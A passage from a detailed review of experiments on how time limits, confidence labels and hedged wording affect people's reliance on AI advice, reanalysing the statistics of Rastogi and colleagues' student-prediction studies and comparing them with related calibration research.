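Nobody could move on before the long window ended, so it was also an enforced wait. In a survey at the end, 15 workers reported using all the available time frequently, 24 occasionally, six rarely and two never. Many of them evidently had time left over in which they could still change their answer. People who are free to leave may not stay to reconsider, so a longer deadline might have a smaller effect than a fixed window. The studies of waiting discussed later address this more directly.

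The experiment had no group that worked without AI advice, so it cannot separate the effect of time on skill from its effect on anchoring. Suppose a control group had judged the same eight probe students in the same four windows without seeing the AI's answers. The AI's pull in each window would be the share of correct answers in the control group minus the share among workers who saw the reversed answers. The table shows three invented results for the control group, all compatible with the 48% and 67% that the researchers observed.

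| Invented result | Correct without AI, 10 s | Correct without AI, 25 s | AI's pull, 10 s | AI's pull, 25 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only skill improves | 60% | 79% | 12 points | 12 points |
| Only the pull weakens | 75% | 75% | 27 points | 8 points |
| Both change | 65% | 75% | 17 points | 8 points |

In each case, the reduction in the AI's influence is 19 points minus the control group's improvement. If people working alone also improved by 19 points, anchoring would explain none of the change. The later experiment included a group without AI advice, but only with 25-second windows, so it does not provide the missing 10-second figure.

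Time limits can considerably affect how well people perform without AI. In a second experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, with 316 people, those who worked without AI averaged 0.66 without timers and 0.51 with them. In their first experiment, where the same people alternated between the two conditions, the scores were almost identical (0.58 and 0.59), possibly because of the habits described above. The drop in performance varies with the design, so researchers need to measure it in each experiment. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025) has a suitable design for this, with limits of 4 and 15 seconds, each with and without AI help.

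The unmodified trials are a weak substitute for a control group. If more time only helps workers read better, they should choose the model's original answer more often on all trials, so disagreement with the AI should rise on probe trials and fall on unmodified ones. If more time only weakens the AI's influence, disagreement should rise on both. Disagreement stayed level on the unmodified trials, which could mean that the two effects cancelled out, or that workers rarely disagree when the AI's advice matches the facts, however much time they have.

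The researchers reversed the same eight AI answers for everyone, so the probe students may differ from the others in ways that affect the comparison. Reversing each answer for a random half of the workers would be a small change to the design and would make the comparison much stronger, because the two halves would judge the same student with opposite advice. The difference between their answers would directly measure the effect of the advice for that student, and comparing this effect across windows would show whether it weakens when workers have more time.

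Collecting each worker's own answer before showing the advice would reveal still more. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* uses such answers to separate the accuracy people lose by following the AI too often or too rarely overall when it disagrees with them from the accuracy they lose by following it in the wrong cases. In the student task, disagreement with the AI rose only on the probe trials, which looks like better selection of cases. But without the workers' own answers, nobody knows on how many of the other trials those answers would have differed from the AI's.

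## Constant, random and confidence-based time compared

In their second experiment, Rastogi and colleagues compared the allocation rule with other ways of dividing the same average time. If the theory was right, workers whose time was set by the rule would catch more of the AI's errors and give more correct answers.

The researchers recruited 479 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and paid them about $5 for half an hour. The workers practised on 15 students as before, were again told that the AI was 85% accurate, and then judged 40 new students in random order. This time the errors in the AI's advice came from the model itself. The researchers withheld three facts from the AI that ranked second to fourth in importance in a model trained on the full set, so the workers had substantial information to add.

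The confidence threshold of 0.75 split the students into two sets of 20. The AI was right on half of the low-confidence set and 70% of the high-confidence set, so it made ten low-confidence errors and six high-confidence ones.

The researchers randomly assigned each worker to one of five groups. One group worked without the AI and had 25 seconds per student. The other four saw the AI's prediction from the start and had an average of 17.5 seconds per student. The constant-time group always had 17.5 seconds, while the random-time group had either 10 or 25 seconds, chosen at random. The last two groups had confidence-based time, and one of them also saw the confidence label, "low" or "high". The researchers worried that switching rapidly between time limits would hurt accuracy, so they kept each limit for five students in a row.

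### Results in the five groups

| Group | Workers | Window | Accuracy, all 40 students | Accuracy, the AI's 10 low-confidence errors | Agreement, 20 high-confidence predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | 95 | 25 s | 61.9% | 61.8% | not stated |
| Constant time | 109 | 17.5 s | 61.5% | 36.4% | 88.1% |
| Random time | 95 | 10 or 25 s | 61.1% | 36.2% | 87.9% |
| Confidence-based time | 85 | 25 s if low, 10 s if high | 61.0% | 37.5% | 84% |
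| Confidence-based time with label | 96 | 25 s if low, 10 s if high | 61.9% | 43.8% | not stated |

(The group sizes add up to 480, one more than the stated total.)

Overall accuracy was almost the same in every group. Confidence-based time did no better than constant or random time, with or without the label, and no AI-assisted group did better than the people who worked alone. The labelled group did better than the AI alone, but the AI's accuracy was only 60%.

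The differences are much larger for the ten students the AI got wrong with low confidence. People working alone got 61.8% of these students right, and people with the AI and constant time got 36.4%. The solo group had more time, which might explain part of that gap. But the unlabelled confidence-based group also had 25 seconds for these students and scored only 37.5%, so most of the gap must come from the wrong advice.

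When the AI's advice was wrong, workers given constant time were 25.4 points less accurate than those working alone. The group with the label scored 7.4 points higher than the constant-time group, recovering about 29% of that loss. The time rule without the label recovered about 4%. Even with the label, workers accepted 56% of the wrong predictions.

### Where the label's gain went

Ten of the 40 students are a quarter of the test, so a gain of 7.4 points on those ten should add about 1.9 points to overall accuracy. The labelled group finished only 0.4 points ahead of constant time, so its workers must have lost about 1.5 points of overall accuracy on the other 30 students. The next table converts the percentages into correct answers per worker.

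| Group | Correct on the 10 low-confidence errors | Correct on the other 30 students | Total out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | 6.18 | 18.58 | 24.76 |
| Constant time | 3.64 | 20.96 | 24.60 |
| Random time | 3.62 | 20.82 | 24.44 |
| Confidence-based time | 3.75 | 20.65 | 24.40 |
| Confidence-based time with label | 4.38 | 20.38 | 24.76 |

With the AI's advice, the constant-time group got about two and a half fewer answers right on the ten low-confidence errors, but almost that many more right on the other 30 students. The label moved workers' results slightly back towards those of working alone, with 0.74 more correct answers on the ten errors and 0.58 fewer on the other 30.

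That loss most likely occurred on the ten low-confidence predictions that were correct. A worker who sees "low" knows that the prediction is doubtful but not whether it is wrong, and so may disagree more often with correct and incorrect predictions alike. If the whole loss occurred on those ten correct predictions, workers' accuracy on them fell by 5.8 points, while their accuracy on the ten incorrect low-confidence predictions rose by 7.4. Because the two groups are the same size, the net gain over all 20 would be 0.8 points.

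Rastogi and colleagues write that the four AI-assisted groups performed similarly on everything except the low-confidence errors. These figures are compatible with that, because a loss of two points spread over 30 students is hard to detect in groups of about 100 people. The loss is still enough to cancel most of the gain.

In practice, a bank or hospital can pick out its AI's low-confidence predictions but can't tell which of them are wrong. An improvement on the wrong predictions is therefore useful only if it remains when the correct ones are counted too, and in this experiment very little of it remained.

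It is also doubtful that the label weakened an anchor. Collins points out that disagreement is the only visible sign of adjustment in these experiments. People might be adjusting away from the AI's answer, or they might defer unless they see a clear reason not to, such as the word "low". He regards these as two distinct processes. In the weighted version of Bayes' rule, an AI that a worker believes to be 85% accurate contributes odds of 5.7 to 1. If "low" leads the worker to think that this particular prediction is only 60% likely to be right, its contribution drops to 1.5 to 1. The worker then disagrees more often even if β, the strength of the anchoring bias, has not changed.

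### Why the time rule failed without the label

Rastogi and colleagues blame the high-confidence predictions. They expected workers with only 10 seconds to accept nearly all of these, but agreement was 84%, compared with about 88% under constant and random time. When the AI was right with high confidence, the unlabelled group was right only 86% of the time.

That drop accounts for the group's poor total. If agreement fell by the same 4.1 points on the 14 right predictions and the 6 wrong ones, each worker would lose 0.57 correct answers and gain 0.25, a net loss of about a third of an answer. The table above shows a loss of 0.31 on the 30 students whose predictions were not low-confidence errors.

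The confidence-based rule also relied on longer windows to help workers catch low-confidence errors, and they hardly did. The linear fit from the first experiment, with a slope of 0.01 per second, predicts that going from 17.5 to 25 seconds would raise disagreement with wrong answers by 7.5 points, but the actual rise was 1.1 points. The slope's confidence interval is wide enough to allow a rise of anywhere from about 1 to 14 points. Even if agreement with high-confidence predictions had not fallen at all, the rule would have beaten constant time by only 0.3 points overall.

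The researchers suggest that agreement dropped because workers came to distrust the AI. Under the rule, workers spent their long windows on the AI's least reliable predictions, which may have made the AI look worse than it was and led workers to distrust it in the short windows too. As evidence, they note that the unlabelled group disagreed with the AI more on average and took longer on the trials where they disagreed. They add that the label reduced the problem, presumably because workers then knew that the weak predictions were a special set.

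The account is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. If workers had come to distrust the AI in general, they should also have rejected more of its low-confidence errors, where they had the most time and the best reasons to disagree, but they rejected barely more of these than the constant-time group did.

The timing evidence is weak because the rule itself gives long windows to low-confidence predictions, which workers have most reason to disagree with. Slow answers and disagreement would therefore go together even if nobody distrusted the AI. Slow answers can also reflect self-doubt. In *Assessing the relationship between subjective trust, confidence measurements, and mouse trajectory characteristics* (2023), participants in an online task took longer on trials where they said they did not trust the AI's assessment, but the link with low confidence in their own decision was nearly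 twice as strong. When the AI's accuracy was low, participants with low trust scores tended to answer very quickly.

One of the researchers' comparisons also conflicts with their figures. They write that the unlabelled group agreed with high-confidence predictions less often than the human-only group did, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. The human-only group was right on 29.8% of the AI's high-confidence errors, so its answers matched the AI's on the other 70.2%. The unlabelled group agreed with 84% of high-confidence predictions overall and 86% of the right ones, which implies about 79% agreement on the wrong ones. Rounding could move that figure by two or three points, but not below 70%. The unlabelled group therefore followed the AI more often than coincidence would explain, at least on the wrong predictions.

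A rival explanation is that short time limits lower agreement by themselves, because hurried workers may make mistakes or overrule the AI because of one striking fact. Suppose agreement on high-confidence predictions is 84% with 10 seconds in any group. The random-time group had 10 seconds on about half of these predictions and averaged 87.9%, so its agreement with 25 seconds would have to be about 91.8%. A straight line between those two points gives 87.9% at 17.5 seconds, close to the 88.1% agreement in the constant-time group, which had 17.5 seconds. This explanation fits all three groups almost exactly without assuming distrust.

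This explanation conflicts with the first experiment, in which disagreement with the AI's unaltered predictions stayed near 10% in every time window. In that experiment, though, workers had no facts that the AI lacked. If the explanation is right for the second experiment, it is a problem for the allocation rule, which depends on people deferring more when they have less time.

The data needed to answer this should already exist. Like the confidence-based group, the random-time group judged some high-confidence students in 10 seconds, but its time limits weren't linked to confidence. If the random-time group agreed with the AI about 84% of the time in those cases, the short time limit is the cause. If it agreed 88% of the time or more, something about the pattern of time limits changed how people treated the AI. Rastogi and colleagues report only the average over both time limits.

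The order of the students may also have contributed. Each time window applied to five students in a row, so workers under the rule saw low-confidence predictions in runs of five, of which two or three were usually wrong. The constant-time group saw low- and high-confidence predictions mixed together. A run of poor predictions might lower people's opinion of an AI even if every window were the same length.

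Chance could also explain the four-point difference, since the paper reports no statistical test of it. If all the answers were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.1 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. But answers from the same worker tend to be similar, so the true standard error is larger.

Nobody asked the workers how much they trusted the AI as the task went on. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), people rated their trust from 0 to 10 after each of 30 problems. When their first answer differed from the AI's, their latest rating strongly predicted whether they would switch to the AI's answer. The correlations, calculated on averages at each trust level, were between 0.80 and 0.95 across three settings. Asking the workers for the same rating after each run of five students would show whether trust really fell faster under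 the time rule.

### How strong the evidence for the label is

The main positive result is that the labelled group was more accurate on low-confidence errors, for which Rastogi and colleagues report *t*(383) = 2.70 and *p* = 0.003. The *t* statistic is the difference between two averages divided by the standard error of that difference. The number in brackets is the degrees of freedom, which is usually the number of people compared minus two. The four AI-assisted groups had 385 members in total, so the test must compare the labelled group with the other three combined.

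The *p*-values appear to be one-sided, meaning they count only differences in the predicted direction. The comparison of the labelled group with people working alone has *t* = −0.02 and *p* = 0.5, whereas a two-sided test would give a *p*-value of about 0.98. For the main result, the two-sided value is about 0.007.

One-sided tests are defensible when researchers commit to a direction beforehand, but these researchers did not register their analysis. They also tested five hypotheses and report ten *p*-values in this experiment. A common, rather strict correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, here ten, to give 0.005. The main result meets that threshold on a one-sided test but narrowly misses it on a two-sided one.

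Pooling the three comparison groups matters more. They had constant, random and confidence-based time, so a difference between the labelled group and the pool could come from the label, the time rule or both. The separate comparisons can be estimated from the published numbers. The labelled group scored 7.1 points above the pooled average, so a *t* of 2.70 implies a standard error of 2.6 points and a standard deviation of about 22 points in individual workers' scores on the ten errors. If the spread was similar in every group, the results are roughly as follows.

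| Labelled group compared with | Difference on low-confidence errors | Approximate *t* | Approximate two-sided *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant time | 7.4 points | 2.4 | 0.02 |
| Random time | 7.6 points | 2.3 | 0.02 |
| Confidence-based time without label | 6.3 points | 1.9 | 0.06 |
| All three combined | 7.1 points | 2.7 | 0.007 |

Only the third row compares groups that differ solely in the label, and it is the weakest of the comparisons. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 13 points. The label probably helped on these errors, but the effect could be too small to matter.

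The evidence on overall accuracy is less informative still. By the same method, workers' overall scores had a standard deviation of about 7 points, so the labelled group's lead of 0.4 points over constant time has a confidence interval from about −1.5 to 2.3. That is consistent with a true benefit of one or two points, but also with a small loss. An 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference would require about 770 workers per group, eight times as many as the labelled group had.

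Some of the reported statistics are also hard to reconcile with the group sizes. The comparisons of the unlabelled group with people working alone have 92 degrees of freedom, whereas groups of 85 and 95 would ordinarily give 178. A version of the test that allows for unequal spread can give fewer, but it would give 92 only if nearly all the uncertainty came from one group. The tests may have used only some of the workers, or data from an earlier sample.

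### The missing group

No group saw the label under constant time, so Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the label's effect from that of the time rule. Testing two time rules, each with and without the label, would require four AI-assisted groups, and the experiment had three of them. The table gives their accuracy on low-confidence errors.

| | No label | Label |
|---|---|---|
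| Constant time | 36.4% | no such group |
| Confidence-based time | 37.5% | 43.8% |

No group saw the label under constant time, and the interpretation of the results depends on how such a group would have scored. The researchers think workers needed both the extra time and an explanation for it. If so, the label would do little without extra time, and the missing group would score close to 36.4%. If the label and the time rule have separate effects, the label would add the same 6.3 points under constant time, and the group would score 42.7%. A score of 43.8% or more would mean that the time rule added nothing once people could see the label, so an organiser could show the label and skip the timers.

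The time rule alone added only 1.1 points, so the existing figures suggest that the label had more effect than the rule. They do not exclude the combined effect the researchers propose.

To fill the cell properly, researchers would need to run all four groups together, with workers assigned at random and students shown in the same order in each group. With scores as variable as these, about 100 workers per group would be enough to detect a label effect of 6.3 points averaged over the two time rules. Testing whether the label works *only* with the time rule would take about 400 workers per group, or 1,600 in all, because it requires comparing two differences. The researchers would also need to report accuracy on all 20 low-confidence predictions, including the correct ones.

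Under confidence-based time, a 10-second window always means high confidence and a 25-second window always means low, so the timer gives the same information as the label, but workers in the unlabelled group had no way of knowing this. It would be useful to add a fifth group that is told the rule once at the start and then shown no labels. If these workers did as well as those who saw labels, understanding the windows would explain the label's benefit. Otherwise, the benefit would probably come from the visible reminder beside each prediction.

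For use in real workplaces, the confidence-based rule would also need to be tested without runs of five, because invoices or scans arrive in mixed order and the time allowed would change from one case to the next. The researchers avoided such changes because they expected them to reduce accuracy, but a workplace using the rule would have to accept that loss.

### How the claim changed between versions

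In the abstract of the 2020 version, Rastogi and colleagues write that the second study shows their "time allocation strategy" can effectively debias people when the AI is wrong and has low confidence. In the 2022 abstract, they attribute this effect to the strategy "with explanation" and add that it improves performance in those cases.

The body of the paper also changed between versions. The earlier discussion proposed telling workers about the AI's confidence. The researchers had noticed low agreement on high-confidence predictions, suspected distrust, and expected that explaining the reason for the windows would raise both agreement and accuracy. The later version made this idea a hypothesis with its own group of workers. The researchers supported it with a 2020 finding by Chambon and colleagues that people learn differently, and faster, from free choices than from imposed ones. It is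 not obvious how telling workers about the AI's confidence makes an imposed time limit a free choice, since both groups had to wait out the same windows.

The revision made the claim more accurate. In the 2022 results, participants under the unlabelled rule scored 37.5% on low-confidence errors, against 36.4% and 36.2% under the other ways of dividing time, which is no evidence that the rule debiases anyone. Readers who know only the older abstract, which is still on IBM's research site, will think otherwise. The newer abstract is easy to misread in a different way, because "improve collaborative performance" applies only to cases where the AI is wrong and unsure, and the abstract omits that overall performance was about the same in every group.

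### Later work on the same idea

No replication of the confidence-based time rule appears to have been published by December 2026. Swaroop and colleagues cite the paper only for the finding that more time reduces anchoring, and their own experiments varied time pressure without linking it to the AI's confidence. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes selective friction, in which people always see the prediction and a yellow flag appears when the model is uncertain. This resembles the confidence label without the timer, except that only uncertain predictions are marked.

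Srinivasan and Thomason ran the closest extension, an experiment that adapted time to the person's trust instead of the AI's confidence. People with at least an undergraduate degree answered two-option science questions. They first gave their own answer, then saw the prediction and percentage confidence of a simulated AI that was right 71% of the time. In one group, anyone whose trust rating was above 8 out of 10 had to wait 10 seconds after seeing the advice before giving a final answer. Overreliance fell and accuracy improved. In another group, anyone whose trust was below 5 waited 10 seconds before seeing the advice, looking at a message that the AI was thinking. This had little effect.

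Everyone saw the AI's confidence, so displaying it cannot explain the difference between groups, though it might in the student task. However, no group had to pause on every question, so the experiment cannot show that the pause worked better because it was limited to moments of high trust. The test was also small, with 30 people per group and one kind of question.

A more drastic way to ration human attention is to let the AI decide the cases it is confident about and send people only the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) concludes from a fact-checking experiment that this policy is best. Participants gave the AI's confident predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own information and, to a lesser extent, because they underrated the AI. Showing people the AI's predictions on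 the uncertain cases added almost nothing to the benefit of automating the confident ones.

In the student task, this policy would cut the short window from 10 seconds to zero. The published figures allow an estimate of its effect on the unlabelled group. On the 20 high-confidence students, the average worker corrected about 1.2 of the AI's six errors but overruled about two of its 14 right answers. Accepting all 20 predictions would have raised the group's overall accuracy from 61.0% to about 62.8%, higher than any group in the experiment, and saved more than three minutes per worker. It would also have let all six high-confidence errors through without review.

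## Showing the AI's confidence without changing the time

The student experiment had no group that saw the confidence label with constant time. Other researchers have shown people an AI's confidence without changing the time, but the evidence is limited. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, found only three studies of how AI systems communicate confidence, with an average of 151 participants.

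The closest match to the student task is *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020). In this study, 72 Mechanical Turk workers predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw eight facts about each person from the 1994 US census, such as age, occupation and marital status. Each fact came with a figure for how many in ten people with that characteristic earned more than $50,000. After 20 practice cases, the workers judged 40 people. Each time, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's information, and chose between their answer and the AI's. Every group had to wait the same 10 seconds before submitting.

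Half the workers saw the AI's confidence, stated as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people. The researchers also varied whether workers saw the AI's prediction or had to decide whether to hand the case to the AI without seeing it. Half the workers had an AI that lacked the person's marital status, and they knew that the AI lacked it. The AI's confidence matched its accuracy well. The AI was right on 75% of the test cases, compared with 65% for the workers' own first answers.

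Workers who saw the AI's confidence chose its prediction more often than workers who did not (p = 0.035). The difference was clear when confidence was above 80%. There was little difference between 50% and 80%, although workers who saw the confidence seemed to trust the AI slightly less when it was below 60%. Workers who could not see the confidence followed the AI about equally often at every level.

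However, their final answers were no more accurate. Zhang and colleagues point out that workers were less accurate than the AI at every level of confidence, so using their own judgment when its confidence was low meant relying on a worse source. When its confidence was high, workers seldom disagreed with it, so they had little to gain from following it more. Knowing marital status gave workers almost no advantage either, since the AI was right 83% of the time without it and 84% with it. The experiment could also have missed a gain of two or three percentage points, because it had only 36 people on each side of the comparison.

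### From a low label to a better decision

A "low" confidence label can lead a worker to give the AI's answer less weight and overrule advice they would otherwise have followed. Labels do not always have this effect. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports a lie-detection experiment in which people wrongly rejected the AI's high-confidence judgments that a statement was deceptive. Even when a label does change the weight, that alone affects only how often people agree with the AI. To raise accuracy, the low label has to fall mainly on predictions that are wrong unusually often, and the worker has to know something that makes their own answer better on those cases.

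An invented example shows why these conditions matter. An AI makes 100 predictions and gets 70 right. It has 60% confidence in half of them and gets 30 of those 50 right. It has 80% confidence in the other half and gets 40 right, so it is well calibrated. A worker with extra information would get 35 of the 50 lower-confidence cases right without the AI. The worker would get 75 right overall by using their own judgment on those cases and following the AI on the rest.

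Now suppose an overconfident AI makes the same predictions but states confidence levels of 75% and 95%. A worker who believes these figures, and knows their own answers are right 70% of the time, has no reason to overrule the AI. They get 70 right, even though neither the AI's errors nor the worker's knowledge has changed.

| Situation | AI right, less confident half | AI right, more confident half | Worker alone, less confident half | Right after seeing the confidence |
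|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated AI, worker knows more | 30 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 75 |
| Overconfident AI, worker knows more | 30 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 70 |
| Calibrated AI, worker knows less | 30 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 67 |
| Confidence unrelated to errors | 35 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 70 |

Always following the AI gives 70 in every row. The worker who knows less scores below 70 by relying on their own judgment whenever the AI is unsure. The income task was closest to this case.

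Calibration is not enough even when people have extra information. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested this in a card game with 703 participants. A computer drew one card from a pile of 65. Players saw 21 cards from the pile and guessed the colour of the drawn card. They then saw the AI's confidence that the card was red and could change their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated by design.

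In one group, the researchers chose visible cards that misled players about the AI's mistakes. When the pile held more red than the AI's figure implied, players tended to see less red. Other groups saw a fair sample, or one that exaggerated the difference in the right direction. Among players who started with the worse guess, those in these other groups switched to the better one more often than those in the misled group, by about 15 percentage points or more. The same quality of AI confidence therefore helped players much more when their own evidence showed where the AI was off.

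### Confidence that is too high or too low

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, compared calibrated and overconfident advice in an experiment. They asked 126 people whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants answered, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence as a percentage, and answered again. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its stated confidence averaged 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third. People working alone were right on 65.1% of the photographs.

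A second experiment, with another 126 people, added help during the ten practice photographs. Participants learned whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and whether each answer was right. Neither experiment gave feedback during the 30 test photographs.

| Average stated confidence | Advice adopted, no help | Accuracy gain, no help | Advice adopted, with help | Accuracy gain, with help |
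|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40.5% | 6.5 points | 44.9% | 7.0 points |
| 70% | 57.0% | 11.9 points | 58.8% | 12.5 points |
| 80% | 69.6% | 7.2 points | 46.1% | 8.0 points |

Without help, adoption of the advice was 29 points higher with the most confident AI than with the least confident one, although the advice was equally good. People accepted more wrong advice from the overconfident AI and rejected more right advice from the underconfident one. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI noticed that its confidence was too high.

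With help, 74% noticed the miscalibration, but their accuracy barely improved. They lost trust in the AI's predictions as well as its percentages, and adopted less advice than the group with the calibrated AI. They needed to subtract about ten points from each percentage, which is harder than becoming suspicious. Li and colleagues had no group that saw the advice without a percentage, so they cannot show whether a miscalibrated percentage is worse than none.

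People can learn to correct for an AI's overconfidence if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge over 50 rounds whether an AI was right about which colour of dot was more numerous. There were equal numbers of each colour, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue. With an overconfident AI, participants were right 55% of the time in the first ten rounds and 87% in the last ten. When the researchers reversed the scale so that low confidence meant a right answer, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern.

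These conditions were favorable. Participants learned the correct answer after every round, whereas a bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays. The AI's confidence was also far more informative than usual. An ideal judge could have used it to tell right answers from wrong ones 97% of the time.

### Hedges in ordinary language

Language models can state their confidence in words, so they are a closer parallel to the "low" and "high" of the student task. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o to exam and trivia questions and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right.

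People who read the models' ordinary explanations were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, they would have rated the right one higher about 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The models' internal probabilities, which participants could not see, were higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. The researchers then had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", which strongly shifted people's estimates in the expected direction. Longer explanations also made people more confident in the answers but did not help them spot errors.

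To estimate the benefit of honest wording, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most participants had no specialist knowledge. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

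*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) gives the clearest evidence on where a warning has to appear. The study's 210 participants read recorded exchanges in which a person told the language model GPT-4.1 which puzzle piece to place. The model picked the right piece only 36% of the time. Participants said how they would respond to each move, for instance by accepting it or asking the model to check.

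One group saw the model's original messages. Another also saw a precise description of the piece it had chosen, which they could compare with the instruction. Two more groups saw the description with hedges on some moves. For one of them, the researchers hedged about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones, which they could do only because they knew the answers. For the other, they placed hedges wherever the model's own uncertainty was high, as a real system could. (A fifth group could see the board.)

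The last column of the table is calculated from the other two and the model's 36% accuracy. A good decision here means accepting a right move or not accepting a wrong one.

| Message | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.0% | 78.3% | 43% |
| With description | 78.6% | 57.1% | 56% |
| With description, hedges on errors only | 73.7% | 36.4% | 67% |
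| With description, hedges from the model's uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 54% |

Hedges placed on errors raised the share of good decisions by 11 points over the description alone. Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty lowered it by about two points. The model's uncertainty was a poor guide to its errors, since 69% of the moves it flagged were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves. Acceptance of the flagged moves fell by 16 points when the move was wrong and by 37 when it was right. Since 29 of the flagged moves were wrong and 13 were right, the gains and losses almost cancelled out.

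People also accepted wrong moves without a hedge slightly more often than before (62% versus 56%), perhaps because they took the missing hedge as reassurance. The differences between this group and the one with descriptions alone were not statistically significant, and participants only said what they would do. Even so, the trade-off resembles the one in the student task, where the labelled group caught more low-confidence errors but lost nearly as many correct answers elsewhere.

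Hedging words can also mislead readers. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that language models attach higher probabilities to these words than people do. Even if a model chooses a word that fits its own estimate, the reader could therefore infer a lower probability.

### Effects on people's own confidence

Seeing an AI's confidence can also change how confident people are in their own answers. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, gave 270 people three rounds of 40 income predictions. People worked alone in the first and last rounds. In the second, they worked with an AI, giving their own answer and confidence before they saw the AI's. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its confidence averaged 80.4%. People's own answers were right about 64% of the time throughout.

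In the second round, participants' average confidence in their own answers moved closer to the AI's, and it stayed closer in the last round, after the AI was removed. Immediate feedback weakened the effect, and participants who received it no longer differed reliably from their starting point by the last round. Most participants were already too confident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards the AI's confidence made their calibration worse.

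This could affect how people treat later advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of confidence in one's own answer cut the odds of adopting conflicting AI advice by about 42%. Li and colleagues found a related pattern among the 90 people who had the AI as an adviser. Those with worse calibration rejected correct advice more often, accepted wrong advice less often, and tended to finish with lower accuracy. These are correlations. No group worked with an AI that hid its confidence, so practice may account for part of the shift.

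A low-confidence label might also make people doubt themselves. Participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) were about a quarter of a point less confident in their decisions, on a seven-point scale, when the AI's certainty was low. Someone who doubts both the AI and their own judgment has less reason to overrule the AI. But the AI may have been less certain on harder questions, which would lower people's confidence whatever the display showed.

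### Two-level labels and percentages

None of these experiments compares a two-level label with a percentage from the same AI. Li and colleagues list discrete categories among the formats that still need testing with miscalibrated confidence. Designers have had to rely on general advice. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025), for example, recommends categories in most cases and numbers where people expect statistics.

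A percentage misleads people whenever its level is wrong, but a label based on it can still be useful if the cut-off is in the right place. The overconfident AI in the invented example stated 75% and 95%. With a cut-off of 75%, as in the student task, the label would be useless because every prediction would be labelled "high". With a cut-off of 85%, the labels would match those of the calibrated AI, and the worker could get 75 answers right again. An organisation that has checked its AI's past accuracy can therefore fix the labels by moving the cut-off, without recalibrating the model.

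A label hides detail, such as the difference between 76% and 99%. Suppose a calibrated AI's confidence is spread evenly from 50% to 100%, and a worker is right 65% of the time at every level. Always following the AI gives 75% accuracy. With exact percentages, the worker can reach 77.25% by overruling only the predictions below 65%. With a label split at 75%, the "low" predictions are right 62.5% of the time on average, so the worker should use their own judgment for all of them, which gives 76.25%. The label therefore provides a little over half of the gain possible with exact percentages. Real people may lose less, since the workers in the income task hardly responded to differences below 80%.

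### How much the label could do alone

In the student task, when the AI made a low-confidence error, workers with both the label and confidence-based time were right 7.4 points more often than workers with constant time. Hedges had larger effects in the puzzle study, where the researchers did not change the time. Hedges that appeared only on wrong moves cut acceptance of those moves by about 25 points, and hedges that followed the model's uncertainty cut acceptance of the wrong moves they marked by 16. A label alone could therefore plausibly produce the whole 7.4-point difference.

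The income task suggests a smaller effect. Confidence figures below 80% barely changed how often people took the AI's answer in that task, and a label that worked the same way would do little to reduce low-confidence errors. But those workers had already given their own answer when they saw the figure. Workers on the student task saw the advice first, so a label may have moved them away from it more easily. The label could account for anywhere from almost none to all of the effect. A large share seems more likely, because the time rule without the label added only 1.1 points.

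Displayed confidence also produced no overall gain, which matches the other half of the student result. In the income task and on the exam questions, people discriminated better but were no more accurate, mostly because their own answers were worse than the AI's. That explanation does not fit the student task, where people had useful facts that the AI lacked. If workers had accepted every high-confidence prediction and judged the low-confidence students as well as the group without AI did, they would have scored higher. Their score would have been about 68% if that group was equally accurate on all the students the AI got right, or about 64% if it was more accurate on the high-confidence ones, at 80%. The labelled group scored 61.9%, so workers could have scored between two and six points higher.

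## Deadlines in laboratory tasks with AI advice

Deadlines outside the laboratory usually let people finish early and benefit from it, unlike the fixed windows of the student task. Several experiments have measured how people treat an AI's advice under this kind of deadline. Hurried people accepted more bad advice in some experiments but not in others. Part of the difference comes from when and how participants got the advice. Some saw the AI's answer from the start, some had to give their own answer first, and some had to ask for the advice.

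### A clock that nobody enforced

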